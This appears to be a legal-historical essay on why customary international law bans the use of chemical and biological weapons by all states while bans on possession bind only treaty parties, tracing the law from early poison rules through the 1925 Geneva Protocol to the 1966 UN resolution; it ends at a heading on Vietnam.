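# Why bans on using chemical and biological weapons bind every state while bans on possessing them bind only treaty parties

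## What makes a rule bind a state that never signed it

International law forbids every state to use chemical or biological weapons in war, including states that never signed a treaty on the subject. Chemical weapons harm people with toxic substances such as chlorine or sarin. Biological weapons use disease-causing organisms or toxins, the poisons that living things make. Two treaties ban making and storing these weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993. On the usual view, those bans bind only the states that joined, though some lawyers think they have since come to bind every state.

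No legislature stands above states, so it is odd that a rule can bind a state that never agreed to it. Crawford (2018), in *International Law and the Problem of Change*, calls the available tools for making law "rudimentary". States consent to a treaty, or they make claims against each other that other states accept or resist, and law develops from the result. Crawford, then a judge of the International Court of Justice, used chemical weapons to test whether law made this way can change at all when the states most concerned don't want it to.

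A treaty works roughly like a contract. A state signs it and then, in most cases, ratifies it, formally accepting it as binding. A state that missed the signing can accede later, with the same effect. A state that does neither is a non-party and owes nothing under the treaty itself.

Customary international law, or custom, is unwritten and binds all states, without their having to sign or join anything. It consists of general practices that states follow because they think the law requires or allows them. Johnston argues in *Rules of Change and the Nature of Customary International Law* that custom also differs from treaties in how violations affect it. A treaty rule is a text, and it stands despite contrary behaviour until the parties amend or reinterpret it. A customary rule is only a "snapshot" of practice at one moment, so every new act, including a violation, becomes part of the evidence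 for the rule. Anyone who claims that custom forbids something has to examine that evidence.

### The two-element test

The United Nations' *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) is the standard guide to determining whether a customary rule exists. The International Law Commission, the expert body through which the UN General Assembly codifies and develops international law, wrote it. The sixteen conclusions are not a treaty, but states received them well, and the Assembly took note of them by consensus, as Johnston points out. Under the conclusions, a customary rule exists if there is a general practice that states accept as law.

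State practice includes what governments do and say, such as troop movements, statutes, court judgments and diplomatic protests. The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, but there is no minimum number of years or states. It should include states with a real opportunity to follow or break the rule, above all those the rule particularly affects. The conduct of coastal and seafaring states matters most for a rule about shipping lanes, for example, and by the same logic the conduct of states able to build a weapon would deserve close attention for a ban on it.

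The second part is *opinio juris*, the belief of states that the law requires them to follow a practice. States do many things regularly without this belief. The United Nations commentary gives the example of rolling out red carpets for visiting presidents, which nobody thinks the law requires. Such practices are only habits. The Commission calls belief without practice "mere aspiration", so solemn declarations cannot create a ban by themselves, however many there are.

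Violations do not necessarily undermine a customary rule. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that states' conduct need only be generally consistent with a rule, and that breaches should normally be treated as breaches, not as signs of a new, looser rule. A state that defends its conduct by claiming an exception within the rule confirms the rule. Denying the conduct has much the same effect, so a government that gasses a town and then denies it also supports the ban.

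### Proving that states may not do something

Custom is easiest to prove when it requires something visible, such as letting foreign ships pass. Complying with a prohibition mostly means not acting. The Commission counts inaction as practice only when it is deliberate, meaning that the state knows it is holding back. Because states hold back for many reasons, deliberate inaction must also pass the second part of the test.

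If a poor country with no chemical industry has never fired a gas shell, its record is not evidence of a binding rule, because it never had the choice. A government that is losing a war and leaves the gas shells in its depots is deliberately holding back. But it may be doing so because it fears retaliation or lacks gas masks for its own troops, and restraint out of prudence does not create law. The case becomes good evidence of a binding rule only when something ties the restraint to a legal duty, such as a military manual that calls gas unlawful or a minister who tells parliament the same.

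The ban on use avoids this difficulty because other governments react when somebody breaks it. A protest that calls an attack unlawful is about the clearest evidence of legal belief there is. In *The International Legal Framework for Management of the Chemical Weapons Prohibition*, a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory study, Serbin (2025) bases the case for a customary ban on use largely on states' long history of condemning chemical attacks and declaring support for the prohibition, alongside their regular conduct. Scholars broadly agree that the ban on use is customary law.

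Possession gives other states much less to react to than use does. Under the Commission's approach, conduct shapes custom only once other states know of it. Their silence counts for little unless they also had the time and ability to respond, and the situation called for a response. A stockpile in a closed military site may meet none of these conditions. North Korea, for example, has never publicly admitted to having chemical weapons. South Korea's defence ministry has put the stockpile at 2,500 to 5,000 tons, an estimate that Serbin notes has not changed since 2006. An arsenal that a state does not acknowledge is difficult to interpret as either a legal claim or a legal concession.

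### How a treaty clause turns into custom

A treaty and a customary rule can impose the same duty on a state. The Commission describes three ways this can happen. The treaty may write down an existing custom, or it may give definite form to one that was still emerging. The treaty may also come first, and states may then follow its rule so generally, and with such a sense of obligation, that it becomes a new custom. This third way matters most for a state that never joined the treaty, and the Commission warns against assuming lightly that it has happened.

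The leading case, *North Sea Continental Shelf* (1969), concerned the seabed. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted the International Court of Justice to hold West Germany to the equidistance method, which draws a boundary at equal distances from the two coasts. A 1958 convention contained that method, but West Germany had signed the convention and never ratified it. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that the method had become custom and bound West Germany anyway, but the Court ruled against them.

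The Court set several conditions for turning a treaty clause into general law. The clause must be, at least potentially, of "a fundamentally norm creating character", meaning that it could serve as a general rule. Practice in line with it, including that of the specially affected states, must have been "both extensive and virtually uniform". States must also have acted in a way that shows they recognised a legal obligation. The equidistance clause fell short of the first condition because the convention required neighbours to agree on a boundary first, allowed exceptions for special circumstances, and let states join with reservations, which are declarations that exclude or alter a clause for the state making them.

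The CWC looks much better in that respect. Its first article flatly prohibits both use and possession, and, as Crawford notes, the convention allows no reservations to these prohibitions. A bare duty not to stockpile nerve gas could serve as a general rule about as well as a duty not to fire it, though the declarations, destruction deadlines and inspections that the CWC attaches to stockpiles could hardly arise by custom. So if custom treats use and possession differently, the reason probably lies in what states do and what they believe the law requires, rather than in how the clauses are written.

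The success of the Chemical Weapons Convention makes it harder to prove that customary law also bans possession. When a party destroys its nerve gas, the obvious explanation is that the treaty requires it to, and complying because of a treaty is not evidence that a state believes it has a customary duty. The best evidence is therefore how non-parties behave and how parties deal with them, and there is less of it as more states join. Yet the United Nations commentary also treats near-universal membership as a sign that a treaty's rules may reflect custom, so the convention's wide membership can be used to argue for or against a customary ban.

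### The persistent objector

A state can avoid being bound by a customary rule only by objecting while the rule is forming and continuing to object afterwards, which makes it a persistent objector. For example, some states opposed the emerging rule allowing twelve miles of territorial sea because they wanted a narrower limit, and those that kept objecting could refuse to have the wider limit enforced against them. If enough states object, no customary rule forms, because there is no general practice accepted as law.

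To be exempt, a state must object clearly before the rule has formed and make its objection known to other states. It must repeat the objection when silence would suggest that the state had abandoned it, and it must show that it meets these conditions. If it later drops the objection, the rule binds it like any other state. The Commission left open whether the exemption applies to peremptory norms, the small class of rules from which no state may depart.

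Serbin applies these conditions to North Korea and finds that it does not meet them. Its government never consistently opposed the ban on using chemical weapons. Instead, its state media for years accused the United States and South Korea of violating international law with such weapons. The country also acceded in 1989 to the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against using poisonous gases and bacteriological methods in war. In principle, a government could have escaped the ban by claiming from the start that it had a right to use gas and defending that claim in public for decades, but few would want to.

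### Which act, and who answers for it

A ban can target possession of a weapon or its use. Possession, in the broad sense, includes developing the weapon (designing and testing it), producing it, acquiring it and stockpiling it. Use means employing it against someone. The Geneva Protocol forbids only use. The core prohibition of the BWC instead covers development, production and stockpiling. The CWC bans all of these acts and also forbids its parties to transfer chemical weapons to anyone, make military preparations to use them, or help anyone else do what the convention forbids.

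The consequences of breaking a rule can also depend on whom it addresses. Custom and treaties both place duties on states, and a state that breaks one is responsible as a state. A prosecutor can try a general or a minister only under a rule that makes the act a crime for individuals. Serbin distinguishes the two in setting out possible responses to a North Korean gas attack. One is to establish the responsibility of the North Korean state, and the other is to prosecute officials for a serious violation of the laws of war or for a war crime under the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court. Many customary rules, such as the immunity of one state from lawsuits in another's courts, bind every state but do not make violations a crime for individuals.

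Other duties exist by treaty alone. Only a party to the CWC has to declare its old stockpiles and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body that carries out the convention. The UN Security Council can impose a similar duty on a single country, because UN members have agreed in the Charter to carry out its decisions. In 2006 it ordered North Korea, in Resolution 1718, to abandon its chemical weapons programme completely, verifiably and irreversibly. North Korea therefore has a duty to disarm even though it never joined the CWC, but the resolution does not require other non-parties to disarm.

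### The states outside, and the case of South Sudan

The CWC had 193 parties on 15 August 2025, according to the OPCW's *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan for the Universality* (2025). The United Nations also has 193 members, but this is a coincidence, since the parties include non-members such as Palestine and four UN members have not joined. Israel signed on 13 January 1993 but has not ratified, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have neither signed nor acceded. The four differ in how much they engage with the treaty. Israel sent six observers to the parties' annual conference in 2024, while North Korea did not formally answer the OPCW's attempts to make contact.

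South Sudan, independent since 2011, is the least defiant of them. The OPCW's *South Sudan to Join Chemical Weapons Convention* reports an ambassador's announcement in 2017 that the country would soon join and had "no reason to sit on the fence". On 24 November 2025 the CWC's parties admitted it to their conference as an observer. Their decision, the OPCW's *Attendance and Participation by Non-Signatory States at the Thirtieth Session* (2025), shows that it had still neither signed nor acceded. The 2017 promise created no duty under the treaty. It also does not show that South Sudan thought custom already forbade it to own chemical weapons, since states often join treaties because no general rule exists.

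South Sudan did join the BWC. *South Sudan becomes the 185th State Party to the Biological Weapons Convention*, from the legislators' network Parliamentarians for Global Action, reports the accession, and the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's country profile, *South Sudan*, dates it to April 2023. Whether South Sudan is also a party to the Geneva Protocol, which had 146 parties in mid-2025, does not need to be settled here, because customary law forbids using these weapons in war whether or not the Protocol applies.

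Suppose South Sudan's army wanted sarin shells. Customary law would prohibit it from firing them in a war. The government could hardly claim to be a persistent objector, because the rule formed before the country existed. Whether the officers who gave the order to fire would face trial depends on which court has jurisdiction and how its law defines the crime.

If South Sudan's army only made and stored chemical shells, it would not breach the Chemical Weapons Convention, because South Sudan is not a party. On the usual view, it would break no rule of general international law either. But it would have to work largely without outside help, since the convention's 193 parties have promised not to supply chemical weapons or help anyone acquire them.

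South Sudan may not develop, produce or stockpile anthrax as a weapon, because it accepted that duty when it joined the Biological Weapons Convention. On the usual view, it had no such duty before then. But customary international law already prohibited it from spreading anthrax in war.

Unlike a customary duty, a treaty duty can also end when a state withdraws. If South Sudan joined the CWC, it could later withdraw under a clause that Crawford describes, by giving 90 days' notice and declaring that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The convention's ban on possession would then no longer bind it, but custom would still forbid it to use chemical weapons.

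## From poison to gas: bans on use up to 1925

Rules against poison in war are far older than rules against gas, and historians disagree about how much they influenced the gas rules. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, identifies the oldest known rule in the Laws of Manu, an Indian treatise from about the second or third century CE, which tells a king never to kill his enemies in battle with poisoned weapons. Zanders doubts that armies followed such rules. The *Arthashastra*, an Indian handbook of statecraft from the same period, gives instructions for poisoning an enemy, and a written ban suggests that people were using poison. In 1271–72, the Shiite jurist Al-Muhaqiq al-Hilli prohibited spreading poison over an enemy unless the army could win no other way.

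European jurists began writing about the use of poison in war in the sixteenth century. Hugo Grotius, the best known of them, thought poison made war too dangerous. Some soldiers also had their own rules. In the late fifteenth century, for example, German gunners swore not to make or fire poisoned balls. These codes did not protect people outside the group that shared them. Well into the nineteenth century, settlers in the Americas used strychnine to kill indigenous people whose land they were taking.

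The first ban agreed between states dates from 1675, when France and the Holy Roman Empire promised at Strasbourg not to use poisoned bullets. Each side also agreed to punish any of its own soldiers caught with them. This restricted what soldiers could carry but did not limit what a state could keep in its arsenal.

### The poison rule in writing

In 1863, during the American Civil War, the United States issued its armies a code of conduct by the jurist Francis Lieber, the *Instructions for the Government of Armies of the United States*. Article 70, in the copy kept by the International Committee of the Red Cross, excludes "the use of poison in any manner" from modern warfare, whether in wells, food or arms, and declares anyone who uses it "out of the pale of the law and usages of war". The Lieber Code bound only American forces, but according to a note on the Swedish legal database lagen.nu,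 it largely matched the customs of war of its day and strongly influenced later codes.

Fifteen European governments drew up a declaration in Brussels in 1874 which, as quoted by Crawford, stated that "poison or poisoned weapons" were "especially forbidden". They never ratified it, so it never became law. The rule first entered a binding treaty of general scope at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. Article 23(a) of the Hague Regulations on land warfare prohibited "poison or poisoned arms", and the 1907 version changed "arms" to "weapons". As treaty law the Regulations bound only the parties, though in 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal declared them binding on all states. None of these texts prohibited governments from storing poison.

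### The 1899 declaration on gas

The delegates at The Hague adopted the poison article without discussion but argued at length over gas, which no army had yet used as a weapon. They put the ban on gas in a separate document. In the ICRC's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, the parties agree not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases".

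This promise covered only projectiles, not other ways of spreading gas. A shell that also scattered shrapnel arguably fell outside it, because spreading gas was not the shell's only object. The promise applied only in a war between parties, and it lapsed as soon as a non-party joined the fighting. The United States refused to sign. Its naval delegate, Alfred Thayer Mahan, argued that gas was untested, might decide a future war and need not cause superfluous suffering. Britain then held back because the declaration lacked consensus, and joined only in 1907.

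The same delegates treated poison and gas very differently because, according to Zanders, chemistry and industry had changed the vocabulary. By the end of the nineteenth century, "poison" suggested natural toxins and primitive warfare, while "asphyxiating gases" were the products of advanced societies, so the new substances gradually fell outside the customary ban on poison. The note in lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases, 1899*, by contrast, treats the declaration as applying existing customary rules, against poison and against unnecessary suffering, to one particular weapon.

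Mahan's conduct fits Zanders's account better. The American delegation accepted the ban on poison while defending gas as a possibly humane weapon, which makes little sense if everyone understood gas to be a poison. The note on the declaration relies on a textbook edition from the 1950s, when the law had already changed.

### Ypres

German troops fired chemical shells in October 1914, and again at the Russians in January 1915, without effect. On 22 April 1915, at Ypres in Belgium, they used chlorine gas instead. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, soldiers under the direction of the chemist Fritz Haber opened storage cylinders and let the wind carry a cloud of the gas into the opposing trenches. The British, Canadian, French and Algerian troops there were unprepared for it.

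Germany was a party to the 1899 declaration, but it had released the gas from cylinders, not projectiles. In the UK Parliament on 18 May 1915, a member asked whether any convention forbade gas that did not come from a projectile. Harold Tennant, a junior war minister, conceded that the declaration's terms covered only projectiles, but said its object was "obviously" to prohibit the spreading of gas by any means. That is a fair reading of what worried the drafters, but a weaker reading of the text, since states that wanted to ban gas by any means could have said so, and they had agreed on much less.

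Lawyers also debated whether the older ban on poison covered gas. Vec's *Juridification, Politicization, and Circumvention of Law* describes how they drew on the centuries-old discussion of poisoned weapons as well as on the treaties. If chlorine was poison, Article 23(a) prohibited it regardless of how it was delivered. Some commentators answered that the law prohibited poison only when an army used it treacherously, and that releasing a visible cloud in open battle was legitimate. Most legal experts rejected this argument.

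The Allies began using gas in the autumn of 1915 and called it a reprisal, meaning an otherwise unlawful act done to make an enemy stop its own violations. Under the later reasoning of *Nicaragua*, such a defence supports the rule. The German argument about cylinders also disputed only the declaration's scope, not its validity. But as the war went on, it became harder to describe the use of gas as a measured response to an enemy's breach. By 1918, Zanders writes, high commands had delegated to battlefield commanders the decision to fire gas shells, and soldiers saw gas as one more nuisance alongside rats, rain and shelling.

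The declaration lapsed, by its own terms, no later than April 1917, when the United States, which was not a party to it, entered the war. Zanders treats it as having ended during the war, though the depositary's list in Overheid.nl's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the use of projectiles* includes Belarus as succeeding to it in 1962.

### Versailles and Washington

The Treaty of Versailles (1919) imposed the first modern ban on possessing chemical weapons, as a penalty on Germany for losing the war. Articles 171 and 172 prohibited Germany from possessing, developing, producing or importing them, and required it to disclose how it had made them. Britain had also wanted the Allies to have a right to inspect German chemical plants, but Woodrow Wilson, the American president, suspected that the Europeans were after trade secrets, and the final text did not provide for inspections.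 The Allies could therefore never be certain that they had learned everything. They also kept their own chemical weapons programmes.

The victors also did not agree that gas was especially wicked. In 1920 the military advisers of the League of Nations called gas cruel, but no more so than other common methods of warfare, provided that armies used it only on combatants. They added that limits on peacetime production would not stop its use in war. Defenders of gas often cited British figures of 180,983 soldiers gassed, of whom 6,062, or about 3 per cent, died. Documents declassified much later showed that these figures left out whole categories of casualties.

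The Washington naval conference of 1921–22 came close to legally approving chemical warfare. A subcommittee of experts from the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan recommended banning gas attacks only on cities and other large groups of non-combatants. The experts reasoned that no nation could risk relying on a promise that an unscrupulous enemy might break. They also argued that high explosives give off toxic fumes too, so each side could accuse the other of using gas after the first battle, and that governments could not restrict laboratory research or the manufacture of chemicals with growing peacetime uses.

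The American delegation rejected the advice. Its separate advisory committee, which the president had chosen to represent prominent public organisations, put gas in the same class as poisoning wells and spreading germs. Elihu Root, a former secretary of state, drafted what became Article V of a treaty on submarines and noxious gases. It banned gas warfare whatever the means of delivery, which closed the cylinder loophole, and extended the ban to "all analogous liquids, materials, or devices", but production remained lawful. All five powers signed, but France disliked the submarine clauses and never ratified, so the treaty never entered into force.

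### Why the 1925 conference banned use

The Geneva Protocol began as a proposal to restrict trade. In May 1925 the League convened a conference on the international arms trade, and on 7 May the American delegate, Theodore Burton, proposed that states stop exporting gases intended for war. Burton acknowledged that it would be difficult to tell war gases from industrial chemicals and that the ban would be unfair to countries that made no gas.

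The conference's military committee found that it could not draw the line Burton needed between materials for war and materials for peaceful industry. The Trench's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015) quotes the committee's rapporteur, the Italian general De Marinis, as reporting that peaceful industries used all the materials of chemical warfare every day. One of the scientists he relied on saw very little difference between making medicines and making war gases. Another thought a chemical factory could switch to weapons "almost overnight". A French delegate suggested that states might at most ban the export of certain filled shells, but not the chemicals themselves.

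Admiral de Souza e Silva of Brazil argued that an export ban would be unfair because countries with a chemical industry could go on arming themselves while the rest could no longer buy what they needed to retaliate. If the conference accepted the American plan, he said, it would also need a convention on the private manufacture of arms. He later added that a powerful state outside the agreement would endanger even the producing countries that joined it. Several delegations had in mind the Soviet Union, which had declined to attend. Turkey's delegate concluded that if some states prepared for gas warfare in peacetime, others would have to import gas.

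These objections would sound odd today, when governments see the spread of chemical weapons as the danger. In the 1920s, as The Trench explains, many governments worried more that one country might have gas while its neighbour had none, and some sold chemicals and whole factories abroad to keep the balance. To them, an export ban made things worse. A ban on use treated all countries alike, at least on paper, and did not require anyone to decide whether chemicals such as chlorine were meant for weapons or for civilian use.

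A production ban would have met the complaint about fairness, but it faced the same problem with dual-use chemicals and would have required monitoring every chemical works in the world. The victors of 1919 had not managed that even in Germany. Manufacture was also outside the conference's subject, and the League was planning another conference on it. The military committee wanted to postpone the ban on use to a special conference too, because delegates had no instructions to negotiate such a ban.

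Switzerland objected to ending the conference without acting. On 5 June Burton proposed taking the text of Article V from the Washington treaty and opening it to all states at once, and added that President Coolidge would call his own conference if this one failed to act. Three days later General Sosnkowski of Poland asked to include bacteriological warfare, arguing that states could make germ weapons cheaply and in complete secrecy and that nobody could confine an epidemic to soldiers. No delegate objected. The Protocol opened for signature on 17 June 1925 and entered into force generally in February 1928.

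### What the Protocol left lawful

The Geneva Protocol is about a page long and provides for no inspectors or penalties. It states that the civilised world has "justly condemned" the use of poisonous gases in war. Its parties accept the prohibition on such use, extend it to "bacteriological methods of warfare" and "agree to be bound as between themselves".

A party could still develop, produce and stockpile both kinds of weapon. It could also use them against a state that had not joined and, on Zanders's reading, against colonies and insurgents, which could not be parties. In the 1920s, Spain was dropping gas on Berber rebels in Morocco.

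Many governments attached reservations when they joined the Protocol. Under a typical reservation, the Protocol bound the government only towards other parties, and stopped binding it towards any state whose forces, or whose allies' forces, broke the rules. These states had in effect promised only not to use the weapons first. If two of them went to war and one fired mustard gas, the other could lawfully reply with gas. On the reservation's wording it could also reply with germs, because the whole Protocol no longer bound it towards the offender. Zanders thinks the reservations only spelled out what the words "as between themselves" already implied, that the Protocol worked like a contract and stopped binding one side when the other broke it.

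A government that reserves the right to retaliate with gas needs a stockpile to do so, and it can defend that stockpile as a deterrent that keeps its enemies to the ban. The 1925 ban on use did not cover possession, and it gave many parties a reason to keep gas weapons.

Bans on use and bans on possession also belonged to different branches of law. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *CBW and the Law of War* (1973) places bans on possession outside the law of war, even though their main purpose is also to prevent use. The law of war had centuries of custom to draw on, while bans on possession had little precedent beyond the terms imposed on Germany and its allies.

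### Was gas already unlawful?

Whether the old customary ban on poison already covered gas depends partly on where the aversion to gas came from. The political scientist Richard Price traces it to the declaration of 1899 and the political accidents that followed, which would mean that gas needed a rule of its own. In BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, a history programme that interviewed Price, the taboo starts as a "dotted line" around 1900 and hardens over the century, more through history than through law. Catherine Jefferson's article *Origins of the norm against chemical weapons* (2014) traces the aversion much further back, to the aversion to poison. If gas was always a kind of poison, the old custom would have covered it from its first use. According to Crawford, the article finds the prohibition in Hindu laws as early as 500 BC, at least six centuries before Zanders's date for the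 Laws of Manu.

Price's account explains the law better than Jefferson's. An ancient aversion to poison cannot explain why delegates banned poison without debate and then argued over gas, or why experts from five powers were ready to permit gas in 1922. The ban survived that year because an American president had appointed an advisory committee with the public in mind, and it became a separate treaty in 1925 because an export ban had failed. Jefferson's view helps explain why condemnation came so readily once politicians asked for it. The advisory committee in Washington likened using gas to poisoning wells, and Swiss delegates in Geneva cited the Hague rule on poison.

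The delegates of 1925 had to consider whether international law already prohibited gas, because the draft arms convention let states license exports only of weapons "not prohibited by international law". The legal committee could not agree. Hungary's delegate argued that the Treaty of Versailles already prohibited gas for all its parties, and Colonel Lohner of Switzerland argued that a binding prohibition existed "even now". De Marinis said that international law contained no such provision. Five Central American countries had already declared in a 1923 convention that using gas in war was contrary to international law.

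So there was some evidence that states believed using gas was already illegal, and most speakers in the final debate supported the Swiss and American proposals. But the main powers had fired gas at each other for more than three years, and European armies had gone on using it in Russia and Morocco. The text the delegates chose also suggests that they were making a rule more than recording one, since its stated aim was that the prohibition "shall be universally accepted as a part of international law".

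A rule becomes customary law when states generally follow it and accept it as law. By that test, the ban on poison was well established in 1925, at least among the states that counted each other as civilised, while a ban on gas was at best forming. A government that stayed out of the Protocol could not lawfully poison an enemy's wells, but it was still open to argument whether it could shell the same enemy with chlorine.

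## 1925 to 1972: non-use hardens while stockpiles stay lawful

In 1925 a state outside the Geneva Protocol could still argue that international law let it use gas. By 1972 no government claimed a right to use lethal gas first in a war, but a state could still lawfully stockpile nerve gas shells unless it had joined a treaty that banned them.

At the League of Nations Disarmament Conference of 1932–33, the Swiss delegate argued that the ban on use already bound states that had joined no convention, and the French and Belgian delegates supported him. Another delegate replied that the ban was only a treaty rule. The conference also discussed how to end preparations for gas warfare. According to a 1973 legal study by the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI, ending them would have meant giving up the right to answer gas with gas. The conference's draft convention never took effect.

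The United States had helped write the Protocol, but the Senate refused to ratify it in 1926. In 1934 a joint Army–Navy memorandum authorised chemical warfare from the first day of a war, unless a ratified convention bound both the United States and its enemy. The memorandum made no exception for customary law, so its drafters apparently did not think custom prohibited chemical warfare.

### Ethiopia and China

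Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935. After an Ethiopian counter-offensive that December, Italian aircraft dropped tear gas and asphyxiating gas, then bombs filled with mustard gas, which blisters the skin and lungs. Later they sprayed it from attached tanks. Many Ethiopian soldiers wore light clothing and went barefoot or in sandals, which made mustard gas especially effective (Grip and Hart 2009, *The use of chemical weapons in the 1935–36 Italo-Ethiopian War*). A Soviet estimate attributes 15,000 of 50,000 Ethiopian casualties to chemical weapons, but nobody is likely to establish reliable figures.

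Emperor Haile Selassie and his foreign minister protested repeatedly to the League. Italy and Ethiopia were both parties to the Geneva Protocol, which Ethiopia had acceded to 13 days before the invasion. Italy said that it was answering Ethiopian war crimes, including the torture of prisoners and the use of expanding bullets, and that the Protocol did not take away the right of reprisal. It did not claim a general right to use gas. A League committee rejected Italy's defence, and the Portuguese delegate condemned the use of gas whatever the excuse.

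The protests were therefore based on law, and Italy, by offering an excuse, conceded that a rule existed. But the dispute was between two parties to a treaty, so it is poor evidence that non-parties had the same duty. Italy annexed Ethiopia in 1936 despite the League's condemnation, and did not officially admit using the gas until 1996.

Japan's war in China, which began in 1937, is more useful evidence because Japan did not ratify the Protocol until 1970. Its army used irritants extensively. After the war, Japanese officers admitted using tear gas and sneezing gas, but said Japan considered them lawful because they caused neither death nor permanent injury. China also accused Japan of using lethal gas and, from 1940, biological weapons. On the evidence available in 1973, SIPRI thought Japan might have used both, at least experimentally.

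After China complained, the League's Council called the use of toxic gases "a method of war condemned by international law". Its Assembly went further and declared chemical and bacteriological methods of warfare "contrary to international law". Neither body cited the Protocol or any other treaty. Some delegates may have been thinking of the 1899 declaration on gas projectiles, which Japan had signed, but it did not mention bacteria. The Assembly's statement is the best interwar evidence that governments thought the ban reached beyond the Protocol's parties.

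In 1942, President Roosevelt warned Japan that the United States would retaliate in kind if Japan kept using gas in China. He called gas an "inhumane form of warfare" but did not say that Japan was breaking the law.

### Half a million tons left unused

During the Second World War Germany murdered people with poison gas in its extermination camps, but neither side adopted gas as a battlefield weapon in Europe. According to SIPRI's *The Rise of CB Weapons* (1971), the belligerents ended the war with at least half a million tons of chemical weapons almost untouched.

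They openly acknowledged having such weapons. In May 1942 Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, promised not to use "this odious weapon" first but announced that Britain had prepared "on a formidable scale". Germany replied that Churchill was lying about its intentions, called first use of gas a crime against humanity, and boasted that its own industry was far better equipped for gas warfare. Each government condemned the other's supposed plan to use gas, but neither claimed that the other's stockpile was illegal.

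Fear of retaliation explains much of the restraint. Germany had developed the nerve gases tabun and sarin and wrongly believed that the Allies had them too. Each side also overestimated the other's stocks. Many officers disliked gas or did not understand it, so their armies had trained mostly for defence and had few supplies ready at the front.

The United States had less to fear from retaliation than the others, and it came closest to using gas, against Japan in 1945. Its military chiefs increased procurement that June but never seriously debated whether to start gas warfare. Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, opposed using gas, which he thought would violate Christian ethics and "all of the known laws of war". In an American poll that month, 40 per cent of respondents favoured using gas if it would reduce American casualties.

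SIPRI's history concludes that the other constraints made the legal ones "virtually irrelevant" to decisions about starting gas warfare. The law mattered earlier and less directly, because it had helped to keep gas from becoming a standard weapon, which left armies unprepared to use it. According to the history, the law would probably have counted for very little late in the war if a government had seen a clear military advantage in using gas and had not feared retaliation.

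### Restraint out of fear

A custom of non-use requires states to believe that use would be illegal, but that belief does not have to be their reason for abstaining. American military lawyers later concluded that because the United States had abstained from gas for political and military reasons, its restraint had created no legal duty. SIPRI's legal study argues that they confused motive with belief.

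This answer is right, but it means the belief needs separate evidence. For most of the belligerents, that evidence suggests they felt bound by a treaty. Britain and Germany reaffirmed in September 1939 that they would observe the Geneva Protocol, which they had ratified. The United States and Japan had not ratified it, so they are the important cases for custom, but the wartime evidence for them is thin.

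In 1943 Roosevelt described gas as "outlawed by the general opinion of civilized mankind" and its use as a crime. That is close to a legal claim, but he presented his promise not to use gas first as an American decision and did not mention any duty to other states. When the State Department proposed declaring that the United States would follow the Protocol if others did, Secretary of War Henry Stimson objected. In 1944 Japan told the United States that it would not use gas as long as its enemies did not, a promise that SIPRI attributes mainly to military expediency. Both countries' conduct helped establish a practice of non-use against each other, but it did much less to show that they considered themselves legally bound.

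A customary ban on possession could not develop during these years because the major powers stockpiled gas. The question of why states refrained therefore does not arise for possession.

### What the Nuremberg tribunal settled

The Nuremberg tribunal, which tried leading Nazis in 1945–46, made it easier to prove that the older rule against poison was customary law. It found that by 1939 "all civilized nations" recognised the rules in the Hague Regulations and regarded them as declaring the laws and customs of war. A state was therefore bound by the ban on poison even if it had never joined the Hague convention.

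The tribunal's finding concerned the Regulations, not the separate declaration on gas, so it applies to gas only if gas counts as poison. In March 1918 military representatives of the United States, Britain, France, Belgium, Italy and Portugal had told the International Committee of the Red Cross that the ban on poison covered toxic gases. But the judges had no reason to decide whether fighting with gas would have broken the poison rule, because Germany had not done so in Europe.

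The older rule may fit biological weapons better. The Hague delegates took its wording from the Brussels conference of 1874, which had meant "poison" to include spreading disease on enemy territory. The US Army interpreted the Hague article the same way in its manuals of 1914 and 1940.

The finding also supports lawyers' later argument that the Geneva Protocol had come to bind states that never joined it. It does not help prove that possession was banned, because the Hague rule never covered possession.

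### Yemen and the vote of 1966

For two decades after the Second World War, the United States avoided saying whether customary law barred it from using chemical and biological weapons. In 1952, while denying that it had spread disease in Korea, it refused to give up weapons in return for what its ambassador called "mere paper promises". In 1959 a congressman proposed a resolution reaffirming that the country would not use gas or biological weapons first. The State and Defense Departments opposed the resolution, even though it called this only a "policy".

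Other governments faced this question when reports of gas attacks came from Yemen. Egypt was fighting on the republican side in Yemen's civil war, and the royalists and Saudi Arabia accused it of bombing villages with gas between 1963 and 1967, which Egypt denied. After an attack on al Kawma in June 1963, the royalists reported six dead, and a British laboratory reportedly found traces of tear gas on bomb fragments. Later attacks were reportedly far worse. Estimates of the dead at Kitaf in January 1967 ranged from 120 to more than 200, and reports on another attack that May pointed to mustard gas.

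Egypt was a party to the Protocol and Yemen was not, so the treaty did not formally protect the Yemenis. The British Foreign Office called the use of gas there "a clear breach of generally accepted rules of conduct", which could refer to law or merely to decency. The United States called the use of lethal gas "clearly contrary to international law". It was not a party to the Protocol, and the Protocol did not cover this war, so it presumably meant customary law. But few other governments reacted officially, and the United Nations took no action.

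The UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 2162 B on 5 December 1966. Hungary proposed it to condemn American conduct in Vietnam, but amendments removed the language that would have settled whether tear gas was illegal. The final text asked every state, party or not, to keep strictly to the Geneva Protocol's "principles and objectives". Ninety-one states voted for it, including the United States and Japan, none voted against, and four abstained.

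The American delegate described the resolution as a way to obtain a "formal public expression of intent" from every country, whether or not it had joined the Protocol. A country can intend to observe a rule without admitting that the rule binds it. But a year later William Macomber, an assistant secretary of state, wrote that states had accepted the Protocol's "basic rule" so widely that it was now considered part of customary international law. This admission from the most powerful non-party is much stronger evidence of a customary rule than its silence in 1945.

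In the same resolution, the Assembly noted that a disarmament committee still had the task of seeking an agreement to stop developing and producing these weapons and to remove them from national arsenals. The Assembly thus told all states to observe the ban on use while looking to a future agreement to ban possession.

### Tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam

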